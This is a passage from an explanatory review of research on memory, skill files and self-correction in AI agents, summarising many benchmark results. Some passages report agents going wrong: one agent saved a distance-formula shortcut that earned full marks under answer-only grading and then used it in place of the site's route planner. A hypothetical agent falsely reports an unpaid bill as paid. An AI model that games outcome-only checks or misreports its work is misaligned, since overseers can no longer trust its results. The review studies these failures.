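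Shuffling the order did not always lower scores. On VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory fell to 52.4% and 52.9%, but ReasoningBank rose slightly, to 56.0% and 56.4%.

The WebArena comparison also lacks a useful control, because the result tables give only one set of scores without memory and none for the shuffled orders. One set is enough if task order doesn't affect an agent without memory. But some WebArena tasks change the site, for instance by posting a message, and those changes might affect later tasks if they remain. Running the no-memory agent in the shuffled orders would show how much of the loss comes from the guidelines.

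### How bad advice gets into memory

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's memories to find out what had gone wrong. Many contained advice to use a website's API, an interface through which programs request data directly. This is sensible advice for a programmer, but the agent could only click and type in a browser. The prompt for writing memories did not mention this limit, so the model kept writing such advice, and the agent retrieved it more and more often.

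Other memories contained advice to ask the user for confirmation. This advice appeared 26 times in three WebArena runs, although the benchmark has no user who can reply. An agent that follows it may wait until its time runs out.

Another bad habit came from a task the agent answered correctly. It had to find out whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour, but the map site didn't show a route. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and used the haversine formula to calculate the shortest distance over the Earth's surface, 21.7 km. It multiplied this by about 1.3 because roads aren't straight, estimated the driving time and answered yes.

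The answer was right, so the attempt got full marks, and the model saved the formula as a fallback for finding routes. In later map tasks, the agent retrieved the formula and estimated distances instead of using the site's route planner. It used the formula more often when the formula had entered memory earlier, which may help explain why identical set-ups produced different results. Access to the true score did not prevent this, because the score depended on the answer, not on how the agent found it.

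Unclear tasks and faulty grading also produced useless lessons. In one task, a user who ground their teeth asked to see something that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave dental advice and failed. The model's lesson was to collect details about a patient before offering medical guidance. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the grading program accepted only "0". The lesson saved to memory was to check whether the customer had other accounts.

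To reduce these problems, Ye and colleagues gave the model that writes memories three further kinds of information:

- the grading criteria, with the result for each one
- error messages from clicks and typing that had failed
- an instruction to leave out APIs, outside websites and requests for confirmation

With all three, ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. It was still two to three points below the agent without memory. Ye and colleagues report a recovery of 31% of the loss, apparently measured from ReasoningBank's own score in the usual order. The recovery may be smaller in real work, where an agent seldom receives a list of grading criteria after each task. The cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

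### Does the result apply to other agents?

The appendix repeats part of the experiment with two other models on WebArena, again with three runs per setting.

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank, usual order | ReasoningBank, first shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most informative case because Ouyang and colleagues also used it. They reported a gain of 7.2 points, while the retest found a gain of 2.0 with a different scaffold and set of tasks. Shuffling still removed the gain, but the agent scored only one point lower than it did without memory. The large loss with GPT-5-mini may therefore be unusual.

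Ye and colleagues also tested a more flexible design on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks such as managing calendars and email. After each task, a second agent studied the attempt and could edit a folder of notes or change the first agent's instructions. The success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. These losses are small, but they make it less likely that the lack of improvement is limited to web browsing or to the two older systems.

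One memory system, Synapse, did better. It gives the agent past trajectories as examples, and on SCUBA it completed 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 29.7% without memory and 31.1% with ReasoningBank. The advantage over no memory is about nine tasks, and Ye and colleagues report it only for the usual task order. Still, it agrees with the earlier finding that Agent Workflow Memory did just as well on WebArena when a simple program stored successful attempts as when a model summarized them.

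The retest did not cover AutoGuide, ACE or other systems that choose or edit their guidelines more carefully. It also used fairly small or old models, and Anthropic's tests suggest that its newer models keep better notes. The evidence is a good reason to distrust a gain measured in one run and one task order, but it doesn't show that a better model with a better system would also fail.

### Skills that people have checked

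The evidence for skills curated by people is more favourable. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, with three attempts per task. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also had three of these agents write their own skills. The table shows how much each kind of skill changed the success rate.

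| Agent | Without skills | Change with its own skills | Change with curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

The agents here wrote their skills before attempting the task and were told not to solve it, so they had no past behaviour to learn from. The result therefore doesn't quite compare people with a system like ReasoningBank. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. In some cases it never found the files, and in others the writing interfered with solving the task. Some skills also contained errors stated with confidence. The losses therefore reflect how the experiment delivered the skills as well as their content.

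The gain from curated skills is also larger than a typical developer should expect. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality, which averaged 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This selection makes sense for studying how agents use good skills, but it raises the average gain. The experiment also didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, which would show whether the content of the skills caused the gain.

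Even these carefully chosen skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken, or recommended a tool the agent could not debug. Short skills added 19.0 points and standard-length ones added 21.5, but the most exhaustive ones added only 0.7.

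The benefit also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less where their training already covers the procedures well.

SkillsBench scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may have used different versions of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that earlier studies used sets of 85 and 86 tasks. Only 79 tasks from the 86-task set remain in the current 87-task set, and some of those have changed.

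### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes how the project works and what rules coding agents should follow. Agents usually read it at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several coding agents on two benchmarks and found that such files did not significantly improve the agents' performance.

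The agents followed the instructions in the files well, tested their work more thoroughly and explored more of the code, but they did not solve significantly more problems. One possible reason is that a coding agent can read the project directly, so the file may repeat what the agent would soon discover. That would also fit the small gains for software tasks on SkillsBench.

A file may still be useful in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. It can tell an agent to follow a team's naming rules, for example, even if the program would work without them. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which these files reduced the running time and token use of agents from OpenAI's Codex family. But it notes that the study did not control for how the text reached the agent.

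### What a model leaves out when it rewrites a skill

Curated skills need maintenance because tools change, and developers increasingly leave that work to models. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly rewrites an expert's skill without seeing any task or result. They gave six models each skill, a one-sentence description of its topic, and an instruction to find problems and improve the text. Each model rewrote its own latest version, for thirty rounds in all, and worked as an agent using the result.

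On SkillsBench, the average success rate was 7.1 points below its starting level after one round, 10.9 below after five and 14.6 below after thirty. All six models ended lower than they started, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. One of them, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had improved by 2.3 points after the first round.

The decline also appeared on two sets of questions that models answered with the skill in the prompt. Average accuracy on logic questions fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the level without a skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% without one.

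Most of these figures come from one run per task, but Guo and colleagues checked the main result with more runs. GPT-5.6-Luna attempted every SkillsBench task at least 16 times with the original skill and 16 times with the final version. Its success rate fell from 39.9% with the original to 26.7% with the final version, which did worse in all 16 passes through the benchmark.

To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. They split the expert's skill into small items, such as a paragraph or a list entry, and had another model count how many of the ten new skills contained each item. For example, if an expert's skill advises checking the output and also gives an unusual setting for one program, a model will probably include the general advice in all ten of its skills and the setting in none.

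After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten skills remained, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models were much more likely to keep items they could have written themselves than items only the expert had supplied.

Guo and colleagues then restored the missing items to see which of them mattered. The table gives average success rates on SkillsBench.

| Version of the skill | Success rate |
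|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| With missing items restored that appeared in none of the model's own skills | 34.5% |
| With the other missing items restored | 30.1% |
| With all missing items restored | 35.8% |

Restoring the items that the models never wrote themselves recovered about 60% of the loss, twice as much as restoring the others. In a separate test with two models, Guo and colleagues deleted similar amounts of text from the original skills. Removing items that the model never wrote itself lowered the success rate by 4.6 points, while removing other items raised it by 0.6. This test used one run per task, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the results are consistent with the first test.

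The damage was worse when the text contained rules that a model could not work out from general knowledge, such as the details of one company's refund policy. On a benchmark in which agents serve customers of an airline and a shop, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9% after it rewrote the companies' policies.

Thirty rewrites with no feedback is an extreme test, and most guideline systems use the results of past attempts. But systems that have a model merge or shorten guidelines face a similar risk, which favours ACE's entry-by-entry edits. The results may also help explain the findings on coding agents, since an instruction file may help little if it contains only what the agent would have done anyway.

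Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the expert's text unchanged but marking the items that the model had never written on its own. They added a note at the top instructing the agent to follow the marked items exactly. The success rate rose for all six models, by 4.8 points on average. The idea is promising, but they didn't test a version with random items marked, so the note may have produced some of the gain by making the agents read more carefully.

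### Testing a guideline before storing it

One possible objection to the retests is that they cover systems that store advice without checking whether it helps. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Anchor that tests each piece of advice first. After a practice attempt, a model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as good or bad in hindsight and writes a hint about it. Anchor then returns to each decision and compares the model's choices with and without the hint.

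Let $P(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ without the hint and $P'(a)$ the probability with it. Anchor measures the size of the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{\bar{P}(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P'(a)\log_2\frac{P'(a)}{\bar{P}(a)}, \qquad \bar{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+P')$$

This measure is 0 if the hint changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of choices have nothing in common. Most of the hints that Yin and colleagues examined scored close to 0.

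Anchor also checks the direction of the change. If the original action was good, the hint must make it at least 0.04 more probable and leave it as the top choice, with $D$ at least 0.05. If the action was bad, the hint must either make it at least 0.10 less probable or leave a different action as the top choice, with $D$ at least 0.12.

In one example, the agent has to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, and going to the desk is the right first step. A hint to go there raised the probability of the "go to" command from 0.835 to 0.995. A hint that the agent had already reached the desk and should check for the clock lowered the probability to 0.148, so Anchor rejected it. Both hints sound reasonable, and a system without such a test could easily have stored both.

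Yin and colleagues built the memory from 200 ALFWorld tasks, then tested the agent on other tasks without changing the memory. The table shows the results with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model.

| Version | Success rate on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| No memory | 61.2% |
| All hints stored | 73.4% |
| Test for the size of the change only | 74.9% |
| Both tests, hints about bad decisions only | 83.8% |
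| Both tests, hints about good decisions only | 86.8% |
| Complete system | 96.3% |

Filtering out hints with little effect added only 1.5 points. Checking whether hints pushed the agent in the right direction added another 21.4 points, which suggests that hints pushing it the wrong way had been hurting its performance. The complete system stored 41% fewer hints than the version that kept them all.

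Anchor's lead over other systems was smaller than its lead over an agent with no memory. SimpleMem, which compresses past experience into short entries, reached 92.5%, and Reflexion reached 91.8%. Anchor's lead was clearer on WebShop, where it averaged 73.5, compared with 62.7 for ReasoningBank and 46.0 without memory.

Anchor avoids some of the weaknesses that Ye and colleagues found. Its memory stays fixed during the test, so the order of the test tasks cannot affect it. An unlucky early attempt during practice could still affect the memory, and Yin and colleagues do not report building it more than once or with the practice tasks in different orders. The large differences in the table may therefore depend partly on one lucky set of hints.

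The ALFWorld test is also probably smaller than it looks. Yin and colleagues count 402 test tasks, exactly three times the usual 134, and the number for each type of chore is also tripled, which suggests that they ran the same tasks three times. If so, Anchor's lead over SimpleMem amounts to about five of the 134 tasks. WebShop is a stronger test in this respect because it has 4,055 shopping instructions.

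Yin and colleagues also gave Anchor human-written knowledge of the environment. The prompt for choosing important decisions includes an instruction that an agent in ALFWorld should heat food with a single command and need not open the microwave. One of the paper's main examples is a hint that gives the same instruction. Such instructions help prevent the sort of impossible advice about APIs that ReasoningBank stored, but they also mean that the agent did not discover everything in its memory for itself. They don't explain the gain from the check on direction, because the versions with and without that check used the same prompts.

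Anchor's test would probably have rejected the API advice, because the advice could not have made any available action much more likely. The distance formula might well have passed. The agent's answer had earned full marks, so a model could have labelled the decision as good, and a hint recommending the formula would have made the agent more likely to use it again. The test checks whether advice changes a decision in the intended direction, but it relies on a model to judge which decisions were good.

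The method also needs a list of possible actions and the model's probabilities for them, and some companies do not provide those probabilities. On ALFWorld, it compares only the first token of each command, so it can tell "take" from "open" but not taking an apple from taking a mug. An agent writing a long report has no such list, and Yin and colleagues suggest comparing its plans or answers instead.

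## Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

A model can correct some of its own errors without seeing correct answers, test results or comments from anyone else, which researchers call "intrinsic" self-correction. It does so reliably only when it can check its answer against explicit conditions. On other questions, tests from 2023 to 2026 mostly found that self-correction helped only slightly or made results worse, because models fixed some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

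### How the loop works

Self-Refine, a method from 2023, is the standard example. A single model writes an answer, comments on it, and uses the comments to write a new version. The scaffold repeats the last two steps until the model finds nothing more to fix or the loop reaches its round limit. The method's designers reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over a single answer from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time.

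In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write sentences that use 20 to 30 given words. Suppose the list includes "dog", "frisbee" and "river", and the first draft leaves out "river". The critique identifies the missing word, and the next draft includes it.

If a model can correct its answer, why didn't it give the right one in the first place? *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues, puts this question at the centre of the debate.

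A model might be able to correct itself because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In a satisfiability (SAT) puzzle, you choose true or false for each of many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list. Self-critique might also help by adding computation. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing a critique lets it do more, and gives it more text to use, before it gives a final answer.

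Models may also struggle to correct themselves because the model judging the answer is the one that chose it. According to *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the signal that selected an answer will always favour that answer, so it cannot reveal that the answer is wrong. The paper found a second internal signal, related to confidence, that predicted which errors a model could correct. The model's visible behaviour did not predict this. Models therefore seem to hold some information about their own mistakes, though asking for a critique may not bring it out.

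### When revising raises accuracy

The formula in the first section also gives the condition for a gain. With $A$ for the share of first answers that are right, $f$ for the share of wrong answers fixed and $b$ for the share of right answers broken, the new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-b) + (1-A)f$$

Accuracy rises when $A' > A$, which simplifies to

$$f > \frac{A}{1-A}\,b$$

To improve accuracy, the model needs $f > b$ at $A = 0.5$ but $f > 9b$ at $A = 0.9$, where it starts with nine right answers for every wrong one.

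Whether self-correction raises or lowers accuracy depends partly on how many answers were right at first. Suppose a model fixes 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones. On 1,000 hard questions, it first gets 600 right. It then fixes 120 of the 400 wrong answers and breaks 30 right ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. On 1,000 easier questions, it first gets 900 right. It then fixes 30 answers and breaks 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

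The requirement is much harder to meet for strong models. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that if a model with 95% accuracy breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers by changing them to wrong ones, it becomes less accurate even if it fixes every error. Strong models may also have less to gain, because their remaining errors are likely to be hard. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. By the formula, the DeepSeek model would cancel its gain by breaking just over 1% of its right answers. The 16.7% figure is rough because the model made few errors.

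Encouraging a model to revise more is not enough to make it more accurate. When *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) used prompts and examples to change how models revised, models that got better at fixing wrong answers got worse at keeping right ones, and vice versa. Similarly, some of the methods tested in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) had high rates of self-correction but poor final accuracy.

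### The 2023 tests

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on three benchmarks where earlier papers had reported large gains. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions with five options. For HotpotQA, they used the same 100 questions as Shinn and colleagues, but gave the models no access to Wikipedia. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

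The table shows accuracy in percent, with oracle labels that stopped the loop at a right answer and without them.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle labels | Unaided, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
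| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |

Every score that improved with labels got worse without them. The HotpotQA results are the weakest evidence, since GPT-4's fall from 49 to 43 amounts to six questions, and its score had not changed after the first round. GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA is much stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look somewhat relevant, so a model prompted to reconsider can easily switch to one of them.

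The gain with labels on the same benchmark required little skill, as in the guessing example in the first section. Two random guesses among the remaining options would have raised GPT-3.5's score to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually scored.

Two maths problems show how GPT-3.5's answers changed after it reviewed them. In the first, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of her 16 guests won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, so it counted the absences twice and got $18. After the review, it corrected the total to $24. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days would cost $75, but when told to find problems with this answer, it claimed to have found a mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-3.5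 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

Reitich used the published totals to bound how many right answers GPT-4 broke. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, it got 191 right at first and 183 after one unaided round. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have broken between eight and 17 right ones. The totals allow any value of $f$, because GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its errors and still ended at 183. With oracle labels, it could not break any right answers, so its rise to 195 means that it fixed exactly four wrong ones.

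### Debate and a better first prompt

Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and two rounds of debate raised this to 83.0%.

But the debate used nine answers. Generating nine separate answers and taking the most common one gave 88.2% accuracy. With six answers, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. Voting on only three answers reached 82.5%, almost as high as the full debate. Debate did improve on a single answer, but this seems to be mostly because it pooled several attempts. Having the copies read each other's arguments was less accurate than voting on the same number of answers.

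Another comparison dealt with Self-Refine's task of writing text that includes a given list of words. In the original experiment, the first prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include every word, but the feedback prompt made this clear by telling the model to look for missing words. The reported rise in word coverage from 44.0% to 67.0% could therefore come from clearer instructions.

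Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer version of GPT-3.5, which covered 53.0% of the required words before self-correction and 61.1% after. When they added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all of the words, a single call covered 81.8%. Running the Self-Refine loop on these better drafts took seven calls and lowered coverage to 75.1%. The comparison shows how researchers can mistake the effect of a better instruction for the effect of a critique, but it involves only one of Self-Refine's tasks, so the method's other gains may have different causes.

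### The case for self-correction

In the main reply to Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue that the 2023 tests used prompts that pushed models to change their answers. A prompt that says "find problems" implies that there are some. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is most likely in a field. When told to find problems, it responds that snakes live in many places and changes its answer to a tropical forest. When asked neutrally to verify the answer, it stays with the field.

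They also argue for a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it picks the most probable one. If a model writes its verdict before its reasons, one unlikely token can turn "correct" into "incorrect", and the model will then generate reasons that support it.

The researchers tried three sets of prompts on six benchmarks, all at temperature zero. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

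| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | Check whether correct or incorrect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |

The prompt's wording matters. The prompt that presumed an error lowered three of the four models' scores by 6 to 12 points. With neutral wording, all four improved, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. GPT-3.5 gained 16 points on HotpotQA and 0.08 points on CommonSenseQA, which is one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions.

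The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that prompting a model to look for problems lowers its accuracy. Temperature explains only part of the remaining difference, because Huang and colleagues had also run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero. When their mildest prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy after two rounds fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Liu and colleagues used the same version of the model and found that accuracy rose by half a point on both. In the 2023 sample, half a point was one question out of 200. With a mild prompt and a strong model, the results differ only in whether accuracy rises or falls slightly.

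Liu and colleagues compare self-correction to asking a model to explain its reasoning, and one of their experiments supports the comparison. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining itself. A review that gave reasons before a verdict raised the score to 75.92%, the same score the model got when it explained its reasoning in its first answer. A review that gave the verdict first lowered the original score to 74.77%.

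Some of the study's gains were much larger, especially with the Qwen 2.5 family. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the 3-billion-parameter version started at 85.2%. A model should not do worse on grade-school maths than a much smaller one from the same family. The larger model's first answers probably had a problem, such as their format, that the second pass fixed. The study also doesn't compare self-correction with voting, which would have worked better with the same three calls if the 2023 result carries over.

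### Models trained to check their work

Since late 2024, many developers have trained "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. As they reason, these models often re-examine a step and try another approach. Several studies have tested whether the older results still hold for them.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. The test places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually object. If the sentence appears to be the model's own, the model may simply stop there. Tsui measures the gap as

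$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error appears to be the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error appears to be the user's}}$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. For reasoning models it was small or negative. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a blind spot of 68.9% on altered GSM8K problems, while a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning examples was right 88.9% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 91.6% when it was in the model's own response.

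Tsui traces the difference to the training text. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". In two of the three collections of reasoning examples, the typical example contains many, 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Adding a single word could have a similar effect without any training. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors without the added word and 86.8% with it. In reasoning mode, it recovered from 84.3%.

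The result for "Wait" may not apply to an agent's real mistakes, because most of the errors in the test were planted in problems that the models could easily solve. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) tried phrases such as "Wait!" on models' own wrong answers, and for most models fewer than 5% of the new answers were right. These findings are compatible with the result on planted errors, because a prompt can get a model to use knowledge it already has, but most of its own errors come from problems where that knowledge is missing or hard to retrieve.

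Reasoning models spend a lot of text on checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 attempts per model, and located every possible answer in the models' reasoning. The models used between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of this later checking confirmed the answer the model already had, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The later checking added only 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy.

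These numbers exclude corrections a model makes before its first answer. Tsui's results suggest that reasoning models do better at this stage, and they may have caught most of the errors they can notice by the time they state an answer. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned two small models on reasoning text with different amounts of checking. More checking in the text raised accuracy by about four points, nearly all of which came from better first answers.

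When a model already reasons at length, a round of critique after its final answer has little left to correct. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from adding self-correction methods to such models.

### Reasoning questions

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison of tasks. They ran five models on SAT puzzles, on a collection of hard reasoning problems called BBEH, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They report how many answers changed in each direction, so $f$ and $b$ can be calculated. The table gives both values for the weaker and stronger ends of the range. The Gemini column is for Gemini 3 Pro, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

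| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5: accuracy | Fixed / broken | Gemini Pro: accuracy | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT puzzles | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 97.0% → 100% | 100% / 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 14% / 24% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 9% / 0.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% / 38% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% / 3.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

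On SAT, the models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so they fixed many errors and rarely made a correct answer wrong. All five models improved significantly. On BBEH, the gains were also larger for the kinds of problem that two model judges had rated easier to verify.

A gain in accuracy can mislead on its own, as the row for Humanity's Last Exam shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved overall, because so few of its first answers were right. That looks more like guessing again than noticing mistakes. On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro fixed only 9% of its errors on open questions, but it still improved because it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The strong models of 2026 do seem better at leaving right answers unchanged than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were in 2023.

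It is unclear whether revising is worth the extra calls, because Stav and colleagues did not compare it with a vote or with a fresh attempt that ignores the first one. On SAT, the agent could also check each answer perfectly with a short program and retry until one passed.

Mathematical proofs are a promising case between these extremes, since a reader can check each step without having found the proof. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a loop of checking and revising solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the loop reached gold-medal level with models publicly available at the time. The developers of *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) went further and trained a model to find and repair faults in its own proofs before submitting them. They also trained it to check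 the criticism, because a verifier can report faults that don't exist.

These systems show that a model can judge work like its own well enough for a system to rely on its judgement. Because they also use a great deal of computation, it's unclear how much revision contributed to their results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* mentions another system, Nomos, that got top results on the 2025 Putnam, a university maths competition, without revising solutions based on feedback. It wrote many solutions in parallel, scored them and combined them.

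### Code

An agent that writes code can usually run it, so it seldom has to rely on its own judgment of whether the code works. When it can't run the code, revising can make the code worse. In the Reflexion ablation described earlier, GPT-4 performed worse when it reflected without tests.

Reitich measured how often revision breaks working code by having a model revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, a model that gets 80% of such programs right on the first try would have to repair more than 31% of the faulty ones to break even. Running the tests first removes most of this risk, because the agent can leave a program alone once it passes, but the test results are a form of outside feedback.

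### Style and constraints

Written work often has requirements that a model can check by reading, such as a word limit or a list of points to cover. This is why Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They note that models can judge quite well whether a reply is inappropriate, and that earlier work had successfully used self-correction to change a text's style or make it safer.

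Results for longer answers are less encouraging. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and maths. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every item. The models could revise their answers over five turns.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, told which items it had missed |
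|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Across all 34 models, revising without outside feedback changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. On a problem about throwing balls into boxes, it explored several approaches at first, but by the third turn it only confirmed that its solution was consistent and needed no changes. Law was an exception for some models, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.0.

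Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise well but fail to identify what needs revising. When the feedback listed half of the missing items, the models fixed those but missed most of the others. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full checklist, but not which items it had failed, its pass rate reached 75.8%.

That conclusion is only partly fair. A checklist drawn from a reference answer can reveal part of the solution, and it can contain requirements that the question never stated and that a model could not discover by criticizing its own work. The comparison lacks a test in which the model gets the full requirements before its first draft, as Huang and colleagues did with the word list. A developer who knows what a good answer must contain should put it in the first prompt and use a program to check whatever can be counted.

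## Is a second model a better critic?

A second model can be a better critic than the agent's own model, especially when it has information that the agent lacks. A different model often helps less than expected, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Even accurate criticism can lower an agent's success rate if it interrupts work that was going well.

### Four kinds of critic

Suppose an agent has to pay a phone bill through an app. The payment fails, but the agent overlooks the error message and reports that the bill is paid. The table shows how four kinds of critic might catch the mistake.

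| Critic | New information | How it might catch the unpaid bill |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with a critic's prompt | None, though it reads the record again with a different instruction | It notices the error message on a second reading |
| A different model | Knowledge and habits from different training | It pays more attention to error messages than the agent's model does |
| A critic with tools | Facts about the current state of the app | It opens the account and finds $40 still owing |
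| A critic trained for the job | Patterns from many examples of good and bad work | It has learned that agents often report payments without checking them |

If the app had shown no error message, only the critic with tools could have found out that the bill was unpaid. Developers can also combine these arrangements, for example by giving tools to a second instance of the agent's own model. A gain from "adding a critic" may therefore come from the tools or the training rather than from having a second model.

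### How an accurate critic can lower the score

A critic's effect on the score depends on four rates:

- $h$, the share of failing work that the critic flags
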